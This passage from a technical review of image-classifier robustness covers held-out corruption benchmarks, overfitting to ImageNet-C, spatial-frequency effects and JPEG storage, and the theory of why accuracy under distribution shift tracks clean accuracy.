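All the augmentations still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, and the broad ones do so by a useful margin. Mintun and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about unknown corruptions. However, about 85% of the combined method's gain comes from three of the ten corruptions (blue noise, single-frequency noise and concentric waves). Its average gain on the other seven is only two points. AugMix's gain follows almost the same pattern.

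Blue noise may not belong in a suite of dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their distance measure may not have captured this similarity. If they had left out blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. So a held-out suite is also a small, somewhat arbitrary sample of possible corruptions.

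### Overfitting to a fixed suite

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold more generally. Developers can similarly overfit to a benchmark by keeping whichever methods score best on its particular corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. By that comparison, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, several of them near-duplicates, and researchers have reused them for years.

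The results on ImageNet-C-bar don't show whether developers tuned their methods too closely to ImageNet-C or whether the methods happened to resemble its corruptions. AutoAugment's result hints at tuning, because its developers tuned it only for clean accuracy and it kept the largest share of its gain, about two thirds, though the original gain was only 3.1 points.

The usual remedy is to develop a method on one set of corruptions and test it on another. ImageNet-C comes with four spare corruptions for development (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered saturation), but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15. Researchers still use them to test generalisation. For example, *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from networks trained on the main 15 corruptions to other networks, then tests the latter on the spare four. Speckle noise is a poor test of generalisation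 here because the main 15 already include three other kinds of noise.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows how much it helps to train on near-duplicates of the test corruption. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the corruptions they could implement, then tested each network on the missing one. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4% when the training included two other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog, which has nothing as similar to it in the suite, rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Accuracy on fog also had less room to improve, so similarity may not explain the whole difference.

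### Held-out corruptions in 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods have the same problem, though some gain more on held-out corruptions than on standard ones. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested many combinations of augmentations on small images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image.

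| Training | Clean | Standard 15 corruptions | Held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 82.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 76.7% | 63.4% | 57.3% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 81.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% |

TrivialAugment with erasing and noise gained 23 points on the standard corruptions and still gained about 15 on the held-out ones. AugMix with DeepAugment beat Mixup with CutMix by more than ten points on the standard corruptions but did slightly worse on the held-out ones. Mixup with CutMix had higher clean accuracy, which may explain some of its held-out performance. Even so, choosing between the two combinations by the standard suite would have lowered clean accuracy without improving accuracy on the held-out corruptions.

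Adding a technique to an existing method can reduce error on the benchmark's corruptions without reducing it on others. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a network's early layers whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted. Early in training, it keeps those parts and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of them. Adding this technique to AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding it to TrivialAugment lowered the error from 70.3 to 67.7 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 75.5 to 75.7 on ImageNet-C-bar.

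The paper's headline average hides this difference because it covers four suites, including ImageNet-C and another that applies the same 15 corruptions to the photographs in ImageNetV2. The average for AugMix therefore improved by 2.5 points even though the result on ImageNet-C-bar got slightly worse. In other cases, the technique helped on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, the error fell by about three points on each.

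Yang and colleagues also tested the technique on segmentation models, using street scenes with synthetic corruptions (Cityscapes-C) and scenes captured in real adverse conditions (ACDC). The table gives the change in mean intersection over union, where higher is better.

| Segmentation model | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
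| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The average gain is about 4.1 points on synthetic corruptions and 0.9 on real conditions, and most of the gain on real conditions comes from GCNet. Mask2Former gained the most on the synthetic scenes but did not improve on the real ones. Results for single weather conditions moved by as much as five points in either direction, so the exact ACDC figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two averages is large.

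### Does similarity explain the results on natural shifts?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from synthetic to real images when a network represents the two similarly. They did not test this idea on any natural shift, but it could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested renditions and blurry photographs, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Taori and colleagues, who tested mostly ordinary photographs.

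The main results on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet fit fairly well with the idea that augmentation helps when its changes resemble the shift. DeepAugment with AugMix changes textures, as renditions do, and it improved accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points. But distorting a photograph of the front of a chair cannot show its back, and the same training gave no effective robustness to ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints.

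Other results fit less well. Style transfer reduced the error on ImageNet-R's renditions by 5.4 points and AugMix reduced it by 5.0, although style transfer turns photographs into imitation paintings and AugMix produces nothing like a painting. In the clothing experiment, style transfer also helped slightly more with partly hidden garments than erasing rectangles from the training images did. Either these augmentations help in a more general way, or human intuition is a poor guide to which images a network processes similarly.

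Measuring the similarity would help settle this, but the formula above needs the same image before and after a transformation, and a cartoon lighthouse in ImageNet-R has no matching photograph. Researchers could compare the average features of whole datasets instead, but those would also reflect differences in what the pictures show. Similarity is a plausible explanation of known results, but nobody has yet used it to predict new results on natural shifts.

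### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Training on one corruption can also make a network worse at another, which similarity alone doesn't explain. Yin and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Wide, low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture, and narrow, high-frequency waves carry edges and fine detail. To compare corruptions, they subtracted each clean image $X$ from its corrupted version $C(X)$ and calculated how much of the difference was high-frequency:

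$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Noise and many kinds of blur have a relatively high share, while fog and contrast have a low one.

Training on noise makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, and adversarial training has a similar effect. This improves accuracy when a corruption damages fine detail but lowers it when the corruption damages broad patterns. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet corruptions. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the suite tests those directly.

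| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted glass | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Noise training raised the average by 6.5 points but lowered accuracy in simulated fog by almost ten points. A developer who looked only at the average could choose this network for a job with frequent fog. AutoAugment raised the average slightly more and improved results on both noise and fog, which supports training on a wide range of transformations.

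Frequency does not fully explain robustness, even to synthetic corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as simulated fog. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content of natural images is in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that randomly disturbing low frequencies destroys the normal statistics of natural images.

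The frequency account is most useful for natural shifts that mainly add or remove detail, such as camera noise or real fog. It is much less useful for ObjectNet, where objects appear in unfamiliar positions.

### Corruptions saved as JPEG files

The way researchers store corrupted images can change both a model's score and how well that score predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts. ImageNet-C's saved images have JPEG compression, which researchers can avoid by corrupting each image in memory just before giving it to the model.

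Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but only 10% accurate on the saved files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

Training on noise raised accuracy across all five strengths of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was applied in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the saved files. The network had apparently learned to handle uncompressed noise in particular, and the slight compression in the saved files removed most of the benefit. Averaged over the corruptions, the gain was 7.6 points in memory and 3.9 on the saved files. These two averages are not exactly comparable because the in-memory one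 leaves out motion blur, snow and frost, which Ford and colleagues could not run.

How the corrupted images are stored also affects correlations across models. The table lists correlations from Taori and colleagues between models' effective robustness to individual corruptions and their effective robustness on two natural test sets.

| Corruption | ObjectNet, in memory | ObjectNet, saved files | ImageNetV2, in memory | ImageNetV2, saved files |
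|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian blur | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Brightness | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Saturation | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Defocus blur does not predict ObjectNet robustness in one version but predicts it moderately well in the other. Brightness has the highest correlation of any single corruption on both natural test sets, but only when the images come from the saved files. Using these figures to choose corruptions for a new suite could therefore make the choice depend partly on file format.

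Robustness to compression is unlikely to be the whole reason, because JPEG compression correlates with ObjectNet at only −0.11 in memory and 0.01 on the saved files. Taori and colleagues also wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for the in-memory tests, so the images may differ in other ways. But storage can't explain the lost gains on ImageNet-C-bar, because Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions from both suites in memory.

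## Theory of when accuracy under one shift predicts accuracy under another

On many natural test sets, clean accuracy alone predicts a model's accuracy so closely that a corruption score adds little to the prediction. Most of the theory concerns why this regularity holds and why it has exceptions. The main idea is that each classifier relies on some image features more than others, and each shift disturbs some features more than others.

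For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, on several kinds of images. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under each shift and calculated R², the share of variation that a straight line explains. The table gives some of their results.

| Training images | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
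| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs | Photographs from later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples from three hospitals | Samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

Accuracy under a shift has a close linear relationship with clean accuracy for some synthetic shifts, but not for all natural ones. For example, among tissue classifiers with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

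When models' accuracy under a corruption and their accuracy under a natural shift each have a close linear relationship with clean accuracy, one also predicts the other, but only because both are related to clean accuracy.

### Why models fall on a line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which two classes are equally common and each image is described by a list of numerical features. The features average $m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other, and vary around those averages with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total.

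For an image of the first class, the total has a normal distribution with mean $m \cdot w$ and standard deviation $s\lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The classifier is right when the total is positive, so its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{m \cdot w}{s\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The second class gives the same result by symmetry.

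Now let a shift multiply the averages by $a$ and the standard deviation by $b$. The fraction inside $\Phi$ changes by the factor $a/b$ for every classifier, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{b}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which is very similar to the logit. On this scale all the classifiers lie on one line, whatever their weights, and none has effective robustness.

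Accuracies still fall approximately on the line if the shift also moves the averages in a random direction. When there are many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights the classifier learned without information about the shift, so the move hardly affects accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' simulation, which has 100,000 features, the move typically changes accuracy by at most two percentage points.

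The argument fails if the weights and the direction of the shift are related. Training on extra data that resemble the shifted images gives a classifier information about that direction, which can raise it above the line. This is how the theory explains models such as CLIP. An attacker can instead aim the shift against a particular classifier. With the simulation's settings, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy would normally score about 82% under the shift. Replacing the random move with one only 3% as long, but aimed directly against the classifier, lowers its score to about 66%.

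### Shifts that disturb only some features

If the features are independent and feature $i$ has variance $v_i$, accuracy becomes

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

A shift that raises only some of the variances hurts a classifier more if it puts more weight on those features. Take two features with averages of 1 and variances of 1, and three classifiers that rely less and less on the second feature:

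| Weights | Clean | Both averages fall to 0.7 | Variance of feature 2 rises to 9 | Variance of feature 2 rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 92.1% | 83.9% | 73.6% | 81.4% |
| (1, 0.5) | 91.0% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 85.6% |
| (1, 0.11) | 86.5% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

Suppose that the variance of 9 represents a synthetic corruption and the lower averages represent a natural shift. Ranking the three classifiers by accuracy under the corruption then gives the reverse of their order under the natural shift. Halving the second weight raises accuracy under the corruption by 6.1 points, but it lowers accuracy under the natural shift by 1.3 points and provides no effective robustness to that shift.

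If the natural shift instead adds milder noise to the second feature, as in the last column, the classifiers rank in the same order under both shifts. Halving the weight now raises accuracy under the natural shift by 4.1 points, less than under the corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues' results on real blur have the same pattern, with a similar ranking and smaller gains.

A classifier that relies less on one feature relies more on the other. If the first feature's variance rises to 9, the three classifiers score 73.6%, 68.9% and 64.4%. Yin and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy on simulated fog in models trained on noise.

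Gaussian noise may disrupt the line, even though it adds the same variance to every pixel, because broad patterns vary much more from image to image than fine detail does. Noise that barely affects the broad patterns can therefore swamp the detail. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues made noise with the same pattern of variances and covariances as CIFAR-10 images. R² rose from 0.44 with ordinary noise to 0.93 with matched noise of similar magnitude. This is good evidence for the theory, because the theory predicted the effect of changing one property of a corruption.

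The theory fits other corruptions less well. Fog mostly changes broad patterns, where images already vary most, so its tight line fits the theory. Defocus blur mostly affects fine detail, yet its R² on CIFAR-10 is also above 0.94. Many corruptions also follow a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why. The noise experiment used CIFAR-10's tiny images, so unequal variances may matter less for ImageNet-C.

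### Similar models and random errors

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the linear trend without assuming anything about features. They start from the observation that better models tend to get the same images right as weaker models, plus some more. In every pair they compared from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of the images. For about three quarters of the pairs, the figure was less than 5%.

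If better models correctly classified every image that weaker models did, each step up in accuracy would add a group of correctly classified images. The relationship between clean and shifted accuracy could then depart from a straight line only if the shift made some of these groups more or less common relative to others. For ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra measured changes of at most about −31% to +38%, apart from a small allowance for rare groups. Within those limits, a model with 70% clean accuracy could be at most 5.5 points off a line drawn through models with 60% and 80%. If the three models made their errors independently, it could be 16 points off.

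On this account, a robust model departs from the line by correctly classifying shifted images that more accurate models get wrong. The account is hard to use for prediction, though, because calculating the limits requires the models' errors on both test sets, including the natural one whose results researchers want to predict.

Accuracies before and after a shift that affects features unevenly can also stay regularly related if the models are similar. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies linear classifiers trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. In its main setting, the training data vary equally in every direction they cover. With enough features, each trained classifier is then close to a scaled copy of the ideal one plus random error in the weights, spread evenly over those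 directions. The classifiers differ only in the size of this error relative to the scaled copy.

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the error rates on clean and shifted data. If the shift adds no directions that matter for the label and were missing from training, then

$$\tan(\pi R_2) = \sqrt{v}\,\tan(\pi R_1)$$

where $v$ is the shifted data's average variance divided by their variance along the direction that determines the label. When $v$ is 4, for example, clean error rates of 5% and 10% become 9.8% and 18.3%. The resulting curve is very similar to Miller and colleagues' probit line.

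An uneven shift therefore breaks the relation only if the classifiers differ systematically in how they weight their features. Ordinary networks trained on the same images may differ little in this way, but an augmentation that disrupts texture could create such a difference. The features themselves also matter. When LeJeune and colleagues trained several network designs to tell even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder dataset, different designs followed different curves. An augmentation that changes a network's features could also move it to a different curve.

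The result covers error rates, not every measure of performance. Even when the two error rates move together, the logistic loss, which developers often minimise in training, can rise under the shift while it falls on clean data.

### When higher clean accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

The line can also slope downwards. In the two-feature example, suppose the second feature is the background and the shift swaps the two classes' usual backgrounds, so that feature's average changes sign. The classifier with equal weights, which was the most accurate on clean images, falls to 50%, while the other two score 67% and 81%.

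*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found that higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy in the hospital data and, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. On the hospital data, Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, varying the random seed and the length of training. For most of the ten, the versions that did slightly better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together at a single training length. A scatter plot of many finished models can therefore hide a trade-off between versions of the same network.

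Miller and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the training images in the same hospital data to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Average accuracy on the new hospital rose considerably, and R² reached 0.77. This synthetic alteration helped with a natural shift, probably because it targeted a feature that the shift changes.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe three conditions that together are enough for a high error rate under a shift:

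- The classifier gives substantial weight to many irrelevant features, which can happen when it memorises wrong labels.
- On average, the shift moves those features against the classifier's weights.
- The classifier gets many clean images right only by a small margin.

For a linear classifier, let $k$ be the number of irrelevant features it uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $q$ measure how strongly the shift opposes those weights, $\sigma$ how much the shift varies, and $C$ the largest margin. The chance that the shift flips a correct answer is then at least

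$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau q - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

With weights of 0.1, $q = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, this minimum is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. More training data may not help, because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with label errors, larger training sets raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift.

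They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, after corrupting half the labels and linking the labels to geographic regions. The slope was downward among networks that memorised every training label, but upward when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones. Half is an extreme amount of label error, and ImageNet models have upward slopes on the natural test sets in the large comparisons. The reversal shows that clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy under every shift, but it doesn't explain why corruption scores improve predictions so little on ImageNetV2.

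Later work looks beyond the accuracy of image classifiers. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports that training on uncurated text embeddings can lead to spurious predictions of performance under a shift. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and reports that the ability to detect images unlike the training data rises with clean accuracy up to about ResNet-50's level, then declines very slightly.

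### From two features to real photographs

The two-feature example fits the uneven results of DeepAugment with AugMix. The combination gave a ResNet-50 no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Lower averages reasonably model that test's harder images, since they bring the two classes closer together. If the second feature is texture, the gain on renditions fits the column with milder noise.

These explanations came after the results, as did the idea that an augmentation helps when it resembles the shift. The example also has only two classes, normally distributed features and a classifier in which only the weights can change. Real augmentations change the features themselves, and a new viewpoint can hide a feature completely instead of making it noisier.

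A developer with unlabelled photographs from a new source can check part of the theory by measuring how often two copies of a network, trained with different random seeds, disagree. Earlier experiments found that when error rates follow a line, disagreement rates follow the same one. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) derives when this happens in a simplified model, and its experiments on two corruption suites and the hospital data agreed with the theory. Disagreement rates can help estimate how much accuracy ordinary networks will lose on the new photographs, but they are less useful for deciding whether to train with DeepAugment, because the augmented network may not follow the ordinary networks' line.
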